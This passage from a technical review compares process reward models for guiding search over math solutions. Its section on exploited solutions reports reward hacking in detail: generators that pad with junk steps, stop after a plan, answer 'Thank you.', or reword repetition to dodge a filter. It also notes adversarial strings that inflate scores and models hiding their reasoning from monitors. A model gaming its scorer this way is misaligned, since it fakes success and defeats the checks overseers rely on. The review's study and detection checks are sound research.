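Coverage is the right measure for some tasks. A proof checker can verify a correct formal proof, and good tests can identify most correct programs, so a single correct solution is enough. For these tasks, sampling's lead at 32 would be a real advantage.

Lost variety only partly explains the reversal. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues fixed the number of finished solutions at eight and increased the number of candidates per round. With a good verifier, the wider choice should have raised coverage, but coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. Most of the failed searches they analyzed had dropped every viable candidate at some step, which also suggests that the verifier chose badly.

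The PRM results need more caution than the OVM results. Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data, and suspected that these flaws made their PRM do worse than their OVM. The last row of the table may therefore show what happens with a poor PRM.

### Twenty-three test sets with one scorer

The PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used was much better. It was the 7-billion-parameter scorer that Zhang and colleagues had trained on labels filtered by a judge, and it guided a Qwen generator of the same size and family. They measured accuracy on 23 sets of problems, from primary-school arithmetic to olympiads, and averaged over the sets:

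| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, 24 candidates per round | 71.9% | 210 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per round | 71.6% | 56 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

At least one of the eight independent samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so better selection alone could have added seven points, but none of the searches added any.

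Each of these averages has a standard error of about 5 points, mostly because the sets differ in difficulty, so Cinquin and colleagues compared the methods set by set. The majority vote, greedy search and best-first search were significantly worse than best-of-8, but beam search and MCTS were not. Best-first search did badly largely because it often ran out of budget before finishing a solution.

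A tie is a poor result for a method that generates 2.5 or 11 times as much text. Cinquin and colleagues did not run best-of-N with that much text, so the table doesn't show how accurate plain sampling would have been at the same length. Only greedy search with six candidates generated less text than best-of-8. It generated about a third less and scored only 1.1 points lower, although the PRM had to score every step. Raising the candidates from six to 20 more than tripled the text and lowered average accuracy slightly, to 71.2%.

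The average for MCTS is a little misleading because of one set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, where it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. Such a large gap on only one set looks more like a fault in the experiment's set-up than a property of tree search, but Cinquin and colleagues do not explain it. The averages also give every set equal weight, including two that seem to have only 14 questions each.

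Search may have done better on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, beam search solved nine of the 30 problems and MCTS solved eight. Best-of-8 solved five, and only seven problems had a correct solution among the eight samples, so beam search must have solved at least two that all eight samples missed. Search should be able to do this, but a few problems from one small set aren't enough to show that it does.

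The same experiments compared rules for combining step scores. Best-of-8 accuracy was between 72.0% and 72.7% with the last score, the minimum, the mean or the product, and the differences were not significant. The sum gave 67.6% and the highest step score 68.8%, both clearly worse than a majority vote that ignores the PRM. Across all solutions, the sum had almost no correlation with correctness (0.02), compared with 0.56 for the last score and 0.58 for the minimum. The choice among the first four rules mattered less than Zhang and colleagues' advice would suggest.

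Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM for the failure of search, because its scores track final correctness less closely in the early steps of a solution. But even a perfect value score would correlate less with the outcome early on, when the solution could still turn out right or wrong. The weaker correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the PRM scores early steps badly.

The comparison across problem sets is stronger evidence against the PRM. The correlation was 0.71 on MATH and 0.56 on GSM8K, which supplied the PRM's training problems. It was generally lower on other sets, falling to 0.14 on one. A search tested only on MATH may therefore look better than it would on other problems.

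### Different scorers and different generators

A study with one generator and one PRM can't show how far its result applies to other generators and PRMs. Liu and colleagues varied both, using several PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and generators with 0.5 to 72 billion.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the generator, search on MATH-500 improved substantially with larger budgets when a Skywork or Qwen PRM guided it. With the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and two RLHFlow PRMs, search did worse than a majority vote. Best-of-N usually worked better than search with these three weaker PRMs, while search worked better with the stronger ones. PRMs that were better at judging individual steps also gave better final accuracy. This fits the gap between the results of Yu and colleagues, who used a *Math-Shepherd* PRM, and those of Cinquin and colleagues, who used a Qwen PRM.

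The size of the generator mattered as well. Search beat best-of-N for small generators and lost to it for large ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong generator has less need of a verifier to select each step. The benefit of using a PRM at all also shrank with size. The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the most successful PRM-guided method for each generator in the last column:

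| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Best PRM-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

The gain over a majority vote is about 29 points for the smallest Qwen model and under 5 for the largest. Picking the best of many combinations of method and PRM somewhat inflates the figures in the last column, unless the combination is chosen on one set of problems and measured on another, as Snell and colleagues did.

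The last column also leaves out the compute used by the scorer. The 91.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model comes from a PRM with 72 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter PRM it was 88.0%. Scoring a set of solutions with a 72-billion-parameter PRM takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating them with a model of that size, so the right comparison for 91.0% is probably the large generator's majority vote, at 87.2%. The PRM result is still higher, but by about 4 points instead of the 7 implied by the table.

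Liu and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter Llama with a PRM beats a single answer from the 405-billion-parameter Llama while using about 28% less computation at test time. Their figure appears to count only the small generator. If so, adding even a 7-billion-parameter PRM that reads each solution once would more than triple the figure, and the small model with its PRM would use more computation than the large model.

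Searches with the same nominal budget can also generate different amounts of text. Liu and colleagues found that searches with one RLHFlow PRM produced nearly twice as many tokens as searches with the other, because the two PRMs favour steps of different lengths.

Li and colleagues' results agree only partly with those of Liu and colleagues. They used a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which had done well in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen generator, beam search solved 73% of MATH-500, against 61% for best-of-N and 64% for a majority vote. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, beam search solved 56% and best-of-N 62%, whereas Liu and colleagues had found that search did better with this generator and PRM. A single answer from the same Llama was right 38% of the time in one study and 49.8% in the other, so the two groups must have run it under quite different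 conditions. Prompts and sampling settings may therefore also affect which method does better, and anyone planning to use search should test it on their own set-up.

### Long reasoning and present use

Liu and colleagues also compared search with another way to use more computation, training the model to reason at length before it answers. Using search with the large PRM, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 91.0% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning reached 92.4% and 63.3% with a single answer and no PRM. Applying the best PRM-guided method to this second model raised its scores to 95.2% and 83.3%, a gain of six problems on AIME, so a PRM could still help.

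DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, tried both PRMs and tree search and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). It gave three reasons for setting PRMs aside. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since labels from models were unsatisfactory and labels from people don't scale. Third, a learned scorer makes reward hacking more likely during reinforcement learning. The generator learns to score well without reasoning well, so the developers would have to keep retraining the scorer. R1's training instead relied mainly on rules that check the final answer.

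The objections to MCTS were practical. Text offers far more continuations at each point than chess does, and when DeepSeek limited their number, the search got stuck in poor regions. The search also depended on a value model that was hard to train.

Most of this concerns training. The same report acknowledges that a PRM can help rank finished answers or guide a search, and that MCTS with a trained value model can improve answers at test time. DeepSeek found that the PRM's benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the added computation, and it could not get a model to keep improving by learning from its own tree searches. These results are a good reason to doubt PRMs as training rewards, but only indirect evidence against using them in search.

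Long reasoning makes step-by-step search harder. A solution may run to hundreds of steps and include false starts and corrections, which are rare in the short, tidy solutions used to train some scorers. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested beam search on AIME and on graduate-level science questions. Wider beams sharply reduced the accuracy of R1 and of another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and did not help GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-32B. But these searches kept the text to which the generator assigned the highest probability. The results therefore add to the evidence against using probability as a scorer, but they do not show how well search would have worked with a good PRM.

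Researchers in 2026 still use PRM-guided beam search with small generators. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that this search brings a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to about the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter one on three math problem sets. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* also tests its method, which picks steps at random but favors high scores, on generators of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters that write short solutions.

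With stronger models, researchers more often score whole attempts. *PRISM* (2026) uses PRM scores to guide how it refines a set of candidate solutions. It reached 90.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 87.8% for the closest rival method, a difference of less than one problem. Using the PRM only to weight votes on the unrefined solutions gave 77.8%, barely above the 76.7% from a majority vote. Most of the improvement came with the refinement, though several rival methods that refine solutions without a PRM also scored well above 80%.

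*KARL* (2026) trained a value model to guide tree search in an agent that looks things up. The search tried two continuations at each branching point, grew several separate trees, and chose the answer by weighted vote. It answered 70.4% of the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, above the level at which plain parallel attempts stopped improving. Taking the highest-scored answer did worse than voting.

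Other groups run the search before deployment to produce training data. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) rejects MCTS because it takes too much compute for long reasoning, and instead uses a step-by-step beam search to assemble solutions from several teacher models. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes using MCTS to label steps automatically, which provides training data for new PRMs.

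Buvanesh and colleagues give the most direct recent evidence that search over partial solutions can still help a model that reasons before it answers. They tested GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort and a smaller Qwen model, and had each model score its own partial solutions by comparing them in random groups. On 131 programming problems, tree search with these scores was up to 10 points more accurate than the strongest earlier method. The result concerns a better way of scoring and does not show that a separately trained PRM would do as well.

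A good scorer could still improve results, even with the strongest models. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 13.0 percentage points more tasks when any of five attempts may count than when only one does. For Anthropic's Fable 5.1, the gain is 20.9 points. A verifier could capture this gain by choosing well among finished attempts, without searching over steps.

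Scoring steps may become harder. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A PRM can judge only what the generator writes, so if a model works out the difficult part internally and writes little more than the answer, the search has no intermediate steps to compare.

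## Recognising exploited solutions: repetition, padding, truncation and empty caution

Solutions that exploit a PRM often look odd enough for a reader to notice. They may repeat their last line, stop after a step or two, or state a plan without carrying it out. Exploits found in reinforcement learning or deliberate attacks show flaws in the scorer, but they may never appear in search, which can only choose among steps that the generator already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the generator, so the changed model can produce text that the original would almost never have written, and a deliberate attack doesn't need a generator at all.

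### Repeated endings and very short solutions in beam search

Snell and colleagues print several solutions that their beam search found, with the PRM's score after each line. One problem asks how many daps equal 42 baps, if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The conversions in the solution are correct, and the score climbs from 0.21 on the first line to 0.92 on the line that gives the answer, 40. The solution then continues with "And we're done!", "And that is our final answer" and a restatement of the result, and repeats the first two of these lines. The PRM scores each of these extra lines at 0.90 or 0.91. In another example, the line that gives x as 1,600 scores 0.90, and several restatements of it score between 0.91 and 0.95.

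Their PRM estimates value, so a restated answer should score about the same as the answer itself. In the first example the filler doesn't raise the score, so it isn't strictly an exploit, but nothing in the score favours stopping either. In the second example the score rises slightly, which gives repetition a small advantage even though it doesn't improve the solution.

Both answers are right, so the filler wasted computation without making either answer wrong. It is also unclear how much of the filler the search caused, because this generator tends to produce conversational text even without step-by-step search. Snell and colleagues print samples from a version of it that revises its own answers, and these are full of lines such as "Right." and "That's correct." To attribute the filler to the search, one would have to show that it is more common in the search's solutions than in ordinary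 samples.

The other pattern that Snell and colleagues describe, solutions of only one or two steps, could more easily explain lost accuracy. A solution that jumps to an answer has few steps in which the PRM can detect an error. In the van problem, the first round of search might compare the single line "The average speed is 45 km/h" with "The outward leg takes 60 / 30 = 2 hours". An accurate score for the outward-leg step could be 0.8, because the generator may still make a mistake in the remaining steps. If the PRM gives the wrong bare answer 0.85, the search ranks it higher, and no later step can expose the mistake. Snell and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so it is only a plausible cause of the decline on easy problems.

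In one of their examples, the PRM makes the opposite error and underrates a correct solution. The problem asks for the point on a line that is equally far from two given points. The solution sets up the two distances, equates them and finds the right point. Yet five sound steps in a row score 0.03 or less, and the correct answer scores only 0.36. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, so this solution presumably survived because the others scored just as badly. A single overrated candidate would have displaced it, so an exploit doesn't need a high score to win when the PRM underrates correct solutions.

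### Two PRMs and two lengths

The length of the solutions that search produces can depend on the PRM. Liu and colleagues ran beam search with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama generator and two PRMs from the RLHFlow series, one trained on solutions from a Mistral model and the other on solutions from a DeepSeek model. In their example, the problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2.

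With the Mistral-trained PRM, the chosen solution falsely says that 220 is a multiple of 30. It then multiplies 220 by 3 and answers 660, which is wrong because it contains sixes. The false statement scores 0.56, the pointless multiplication 0.87 and the final answer 0.81. With the DeepSeek-trained PRM, the solution tries 200, 220, 2200, 2020 and 22000, adding up the digits each time, and arrives at the correct answer, 2220, which also scores 0.81. Liu and colleagues count 890 tokens for the first solution and 2,419 for the second, which fits the nearly twofold difference in tokens between the two PRMs across their experiments.

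Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the training data. The Mistral solutions averaged 237 tokens, with 47 per step, and the DeepSeek solutions averaged 333, with 58 per step. Both PRMs started from the same Llama model, so the base model can't be the reason. But the explanation is still a guess, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge by writing "may lead to". The training solutions differed in length by 40%, while the search outputs differed by nearly 100%. The two sets of solutions also came from different models, so they surely differed in more than length. A better test would be to train one PRM on short solutions and another on long ones, all from the same model.

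A PRM that leads to longer solutions does not necessarily give better ones. In the same study, searches with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM used more tokens than searches with the Skywork PRM of the same size but were about equally accurate.

### Wrong steps that score highly

An ordinary mistake in confident prose is harder to spot than repetition or an odd length. Liu and colleagues include an example in their catalogue of scoring errors. In a triangle with a right angle at E, side EF is 7 and sin D is 0.7, and the problem asks for DE. The solution correctly defines sine as the opposite side divided by the hypotenuse, but then writes sin D = EF/DE, although the hypotenuse is DF. It therefore gives DE as 10, while the right answer is √51, about 7.1. The faulty step scores 0.90 and the final answer scores 0.99. Changing the aggregation rule wouldn't help much here, because 0.90 is the lowest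 score in the solution.

In a solution to an AIME geometry problem, the wrong final answer, 157, scored 0.92 (the right answer is 113), while the opening paragraph scored only 0.20 and a later one 0.66. A search that used the last score would have ranked this solution highly, while one that used the minimum would have ranked it low. Liu and colleagues also found low scores on correct work. One solution simplifies √242 to 11√2 without a mistake, yet its score falls from 0.90 to 0.46 along the way.

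In their last example, the placement of line breaks changes the score of the final step. Two solutions to a problem about bags of coins reach the same right answer, 203, by nearly the same argument. One ends with a 31-token step that scores 0.68, and the other with a 283-token step that scores 0.12. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to a bias about step length. It may also arise because the long step contains calculations that the other solution spread over several steps, so the PRM had to score them all at once.

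*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason why PRMs overlook errors. Even a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first mistake, so correct steps outnumber wrong ones in the training data. A solution that goes wrong at its seventh step contributes six positive labels and one negative label if labelling stops there. A PRM trained on such data with the usual loss is biased towards scoring steps as correct, and gives a step a low score only when there is strong evidence against it. A fluent step that misapplies a correctly stated rule provides little such evidence. The paper finds this bias both in PRMs that output only a score and in PRMs that write out their reasoning first.

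### Rewards that grow with every step

Reinforcement learning produces stranger text. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. Its reward was the sum of the PRM's scores for every step, plus a reward for a correct final answer. The PRM had been trained on rollout labels.

One of the resulting solutions starts with "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers.", "Establish formula.", "Plug numbers into formula." and "Solve." These steps score between 0.93 and 0.98, although the solution contains no pattern, numbers or formula. Later steps consist of an emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing". The total reward was 146.42, and a single step can score at most 1, so the solution must have had at least 147 steps.

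Before training, the generator solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training with a reward for right answers alone raised its solve rate to 30.6%. When the PRM's scores were added to the reward, the rate fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training problems, and later passes lowered it further.

Two faults combined to produce this. The PRM wrongly scored "Solve." at 0.93. It scored the emoji and "nothing" roughly correctly, between 0.12 and 0.20, but the generator still wrote them because the step scores were summed, so adding a step that scored even 0.12 gave a higher total than stopping. A better PRM would fix only the first fault.

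The researchers confirmed this without any training by padding correct solutions with nonsense steps at the end ("Step done.", "Step end."), a repeated step from the middle, or a repeated last sentence. When the PRM's step scores were summed, solutions padded with nonsense or a repeated middle step scored far higher than the originals. The common remedies of dividing the total by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed penalty per step could still favor some kinds of padding.

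Two other changes did stop padding from raising the total score. One caps each step's score at zero, leaving only penalties for bad steps. The other replaces each score with the difference between neighbouring scores, so that the terms cancel when added and the total no longer depends on the number of steps. With both changes, the generator reached 31.4%, so the PRM no longer did damage, but it added less than a percentage point over training on right answers alone.

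A search that ranks solutions by the sum of step scores has the same weakness, which fits the sum's poor results in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments. A search that uses the last score or the minimum wouldn't reward a hundred junk steps in this way, but it could still choose "Establish formula." over a line of real algebra, because that choice depends on the PRM's score for one step. Generators write such headings without special training, so a search would have plenty to choose from.

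### Plans without answers, giant steps and "Thank you."

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) identified summing a PRM's scores as the likely main cause of exploitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it as the reward for several Qwen2.5 models. The PRM was respectable for its time, with an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench. When they summed its scores, training collapsed by the 25th update. By the 80th, the average score on five sets of mathematics problems had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

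The collapsed generator wrote plans instead of solutions. Asked for the value of a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings, the last of which says to add the results "to arrive at the final numerical value", but it never gave a value. Cheng and colleagues report that planning steps scored much higher than other steps, while steps with wrong working got negative scores. One likely reason is that a plan contains little that can be wrong.

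Suppose a process reward model gives three planning steps 0.8 each and the six working steps after them an average of −0.2. The full solution's scores sum to 1.2, but stopping after the plan gives 2.4. Training the generator to maximise the sum therefore teaches it to stop after the plan.

Cheng and colleagues proposed using the minimum instead, so that the worst step determines the reward and later steps add no reward. This kept training stable for much longer, and the generator averaged 49.3%, about the same as one trained on correct answers (48.3%). But the minimum doesn't remove the incentive to stop early. In the invented example, the full solution has a minimum of −0.5, compared with 0.8 for the plan alone. At update 270, the PRM's reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The generator had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at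 all.

The PRM scores each step from left to right, using only the text so far. "Thank you." contains no mistake and would be harmless as an opening remark. It is worthless as a complete answer, but the PRM scores it without any information that the answer ends there. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and they consider it unavoidable with this kind of scorer. They suggest a verifier that writes out its own reasoning, although such verifiers can be exploited in other ways.

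Giving the generator the true answer to about one training problem in ten did prevent it. That mixture also produced the best average, 53.3%, but nearly all of its advantage over training on right answers came from one small set of competition problems, so the advantage is weak evidence for the mixture.

Another exploit came mostly from the training rule rather than from what the PRM scored highly. An early version of the rule penalized solutions with many steps, so the generator stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps. The PRM then scored each whole solution as a single step. In one example, the problem asks for the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The correct answer is 30, but the generator places the corners in positions that don't fit those lengths and gets √545, about 23.3. The error comes early, but the step containing it gets no score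 of its own. A search could also select such solutions if the PRM scored one long paragraph above the same work split into steps.

Repetition returned when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on the PRM's scores. At update 361, long and highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers began to appear, and because they earned full marks, training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers stopped rewarding solutions that repeated a lot of text word for word, the generator learned to restate the same content in different words. The PRM didn't penalize this either, presumably because its training data contained nothing like it.

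The same scorer can hold up in best-of-N selection but fail in training. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained generators against earlier types of PRM and saw rewards rise while accuracy fell. When they used an ordinary PRM to choose among finished solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MATH-500 was 54.2% with 8 samples and 54.6% with 128. Choosing from more samples didn't help, but it did no visible harm. This is a good reason not to assume that a PRM that fails in training will also fail in search.

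### High scores from a generator that can't solve the problems

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report an especially large gap between score and accuracy in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. In one run, the reward was the last score from the smallest Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%, or about one problem.

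This experiment shows that a generator can earn very high scores without being able to do the mathematics. It doesn't show that a PRM ruined a capable model, because this generator could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. The collapse Cheng and colleagues reported is better evidence of that. The experiment was also a hard test for the PRM, since there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. A search with a weak generator and hard problems has a milder form of the same difficulty, because nearly all its candidates are wrong.

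Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the gain came from wording. On problems from AIME 2025, the untrained generator's solutions had an average score of 0.246 and the trained generator's 0.641. They had the trained generator's solutions rephrased with the mathematics unchanged, and the average fell to 0.472. The share of the gain lost was

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = 0.43$$

The generator's phrasing of its solutions accounted for 43% of the improvement. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved. Accuracy stayed near zero, so much of that 57% probably came from elaborate but incorrect mathematics.

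The generator exploited the Qwen PRM differently. This PRM is meant to identify the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum score over steps as the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy dropped to zero. Every solution consisted of the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM correctly found no error in that sentence, and because it was the only step, its perfect score was also the minimum. "Thank you." worked on Cheng and colleagues' PRM for the same reason.

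A search is unlikely to fail this completely, because it would have to find a solution that ends after its opening sentence, and a program can discard any solution without an answer. But generators often begin with such a sentence. A search with the same PRM could prefer it to a first step with real content, then prefer another harmless remark in the next round. This would waste rounds without ever producing a low score. Lightman and colleagues' annotators ended up with endless neutral steps in the same way.

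Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the PRMs directly. They found that meaningless strings could raise the smallest Skywork PRM's scores for flawed solutions above 0.9, but the attacks mostly failed on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork and Qwen PRMs.

### Do PRMs favor long or careful-sounding steps?

The evidence that PRMs reward verbosity is weak, although people often say that they reward verbose, cautious prose. Tiwari and colleagues had a language model lengthen or shorten the wording of existing solutions without changing the mathematics, then rescored them. Lengthening lowered the average score by 0.01 with the Qwen PRM and 0.03 with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. Shortening lowered it by 0.01 and 0.04, respectively. Rephrasing and reordering within a step made equally little difference.

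Several other results suggest that search can favour shorter solutions. Cinquin and colleagues' tree searches produced solutions with fewer steps and tokens than best-of-N did, even though the searches generated far more text along the way. They tested only one generator and one PRM, and the shorter solutions may simply have had fewer wrong turns. Snell and colleagues' one-step solutions, the 31-token ending in the coin problem and the score of 0.93 for "Solve." also don't fit a preference for long steps. Liu and colleagues' two RLHFlow PRMs led to different lengths with the same generator, so any bias towards length seems to depend on the particular PRM.

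Rewording changed scores only slightly in Tiwari and colleagues' test, but it lowered the scores of the trained generator's solutions by 0.17. The PRMs were of different sizes (the small Skywork model in training, the larger one in the rewording test), which may explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the kind of solution. Training had filled the generator's solutions with phrasing the PRM overrates, and rewording removed it. Ordinary solutions rarely contain such phrasing, so rewording them has little effect. A PRM can therefore pass a rewording test on ordinary solutions and still be exploited under optimization.

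There is little direct evidence about phrases that hedge or claim to check the work. The closest is *PAPO* (2026), which compares two generators, one trained on outcomes alone and the other with an added process reward based on a grading rubric. On olympiad problems that both solved, the generator trained with the process reward explicitly checked its answer in 47.7% of its solutions, compared with 22.7% for the other. *PAPO* attributes this to higher process scores for solutions that include a check. In its example, the generator finds x = 9 and confirms it by substituting 9 into the original equation. This is a real check, so rewarding it seems right. The comparison covers only correct solutions, so it doesn't show whether the scorer would also reward "I have checked this carefully" after a wrong answer.

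In one of Snell and colleagues' examples, a problem about an equally distant point, adding "That's correct." raised the score from 0.36 to 0.39. This is a small change on a single correct answer, so it doesn't show whether such phrases raise scores in general.

The two collapsed generators suggest a different explanation for why cautious text scores well. "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and "Happy Birthday." both scored highly, though only the first sounds careful. Neither makes a mathematical claim, so a scorer of correctness has nothing to mark as wrong. If this explanation is right, a search guided by such a scorer will increasingly favour steps that claim less, however they are phrased.

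### Checks to run on a search

A useful first plot shows the score and accuracy of the chosen solutions as the budget grows, on problems with known answers. The score will almost always rise, and the winner's curse can widen the gap between the two lines without any exploit. Accuracy that falls while the score keeps rising is the warning sign. It helps to plot easy and hard problems separately, because Snell and colleagues found the decline only on the easy ones.

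Rewording solutions and rescoring them shows how much of a high score depends on wording. A different language model rewords the solutions that the search chose. After a check that the mathematics is the same, the formula above gives the share of the gain lost. Some loss is normal, because rewording may remove a lucky scoring error that helped the chosen solution win. Rewording the winners of a best-of-N run with the same number of samples provides a baseline, and a larger loss in the search's solutions suggests exploitation.

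Padding can be tested without running a search. The test adds a restated answer, a repeated middle step or a line such as "Step done." to some right and some wrong solutions, then rescores them with the aggregation rule that the search will use. If the total goes up, the rule rewards padding. The wrong solutions matter most, because if padding raises their scores, it can change which answer is selected. It also helps to score a few texts with no content, such as a bare plan, a greeting and an opening sentence, because Cheng and colleagues' and Tiwari and colleagues' generators ended up producing these.

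Swapping the question tests whether the PRM takes any notice of the problem. A solution about walking to work should score close to zero when the question is about the length of a rope. Tiwari and colleagues ran this test and three others that should also lower the score. Their table gives these average changes:

| Change | Qwen PRM, 7B | Skywork PRM, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the solution with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
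| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

*Reward Under Attack* contradicts the first row in its text, which says that the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes unrelated questions, most often by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly fails to notice them. In the table, the Qwen PRM reacts more strongly, and the Skywork PRM's average of −0.20 is hard to reconcile with a typical drop of 0.8. One caption also says the Qwen PRM misses false assumptions, but the table gives it an average drop of 0.78 for them. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the ranking of the two PRMs on these tests isn't safe to use, and anyone who depends on either PRM should rerun the test.

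In the last row, a small drop when the question is missing is less worrying than a small drop when the question is wrong. A solution often restates the figures it uses, so a PRM can check much of the arithmetic without the question.

Repeated steps and length are easy to monitor on every run, with or without known answers. Cheng and colleagues flagged solutions above a fixed level of exact repetition, but their generator then repeated steps in different words, which the check missed. A count of repeated steps should therefore include reworded ones, which another language model can judge. Useful measures of length are the number of steps, the tokens per step and the share of solutions that end without an answer. Comparing all of these measures with those of ordinary samples for the same problems, ideally correct ones, can reveal changes in either direction. Both directions matter because Snell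 and colleagues' searches produced endings that were too long and solutions that were too short with the same PRM.

The wrong answer to the triangle problem would pass nearly all of these checks. It has a normal length, repeats nothing and contains no filler, and rewording it would leave the mistake in place. A plot would not distinguish it from other wrong answers. To find errors like this, someone has to read the highest-scored wrong solutions and note where the first mistake occurs and what score the PRM gave it. A few dozen are enough to see whether the same kind of mistake recurs.

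## Choosing between outcome, process and generative verifiers

The PRM that missed the error in the triangle problem had to score the step in a single pass, without writing out any working. A verifier that first wrote out a check might have identified DF as the hypotenuse. But search favors solutions whose errors the verifier misses, so a verifier that finds more errors in ordinary solutions isn't necessarily safer to search against. Anyone choosing a verifier also needs to know whether it can score unfinished work, how much compute each score takes, what kinds of flawed work it scores too highly, and whether it stays accurate as the search grows.

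### Learning to score steps from final answers

An ORM normally scores only finished solutions, while an outcome-supervised value model (OVM) learns from the same right-or-wrong labels but can score partial ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OVM is trained. Every step in a solution gets a target of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with the same cross-entropy loss per step as in PRM training.

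Many of these targets are individually misleading. A sound opening gets a 0 if a later mistake leads to a wrong answer, and a faulty one gets a 1 if the generator still reaches the right answer. But the targets become useful when averaged over many solutions. Suppose ten training solutions to the van problem begin with "The outward leg takes 60 / 30 = 2 hours", and eight of them end correctly. The target after that step is 1 eight times and 0 twice, so the loss is lowest when the score is 0.8, which is the value of the partial solution. The OVM therefore learns to predict value without anyone labelling a step. Few real solutions share exactly the same wording, so the model has to average over similar steps.

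Labels for an OVM take much less compute to produce than labels estimated from rollouts. Running eight rollouts from every step of a ten-step solution generates about 360 extra steps, which is enough text for another 36 complete solutions to train the OVM on.

An OVM shares the weaknesses of other value scores. For example, its scores depend on the generator, and it penalises mistakes only lightly if the generator often repairs them. It could also learn to reward features that merely accompany right answers, such as neat notation.

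### Outcome and step labels in the same beam search

Gan and colleagues trained several scorers from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used each to guide a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. Their beam search kept four partial solutions and sampled 4, 8 or 12 next steps from each, giving pools of 16, 32 or 48 candidates. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, where a single answer from this generator is right 65.8% of the time. The best-of-N column averages accuracy over five sample sizes from 8 to 128. The last column gives the average F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a scorer finds the first wrong step.

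| Scorer | Best-of-N | Beam, pool of 16 | Beam, pool of 32 | Beam, pool of 48 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, human step labels | 76.0 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 56.6 |
| OVM | 77.9 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 37.6 |
| PRM with pseudo-labels | 65.8 | 68.2 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning state propagation | 78.3 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 79.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 75.8 | 70.5 |

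Searches guided by the OVM were 11 to 15 points more accurate than those guided by the PRM trained on human labels. They were about as accurate as those guided by the larger Qwen PRM, which was trained on far more step labels. On Gaokao, a set of problems from China's college entrance exam, the OVM beat the Qwen PRM by 3 to 9 points.

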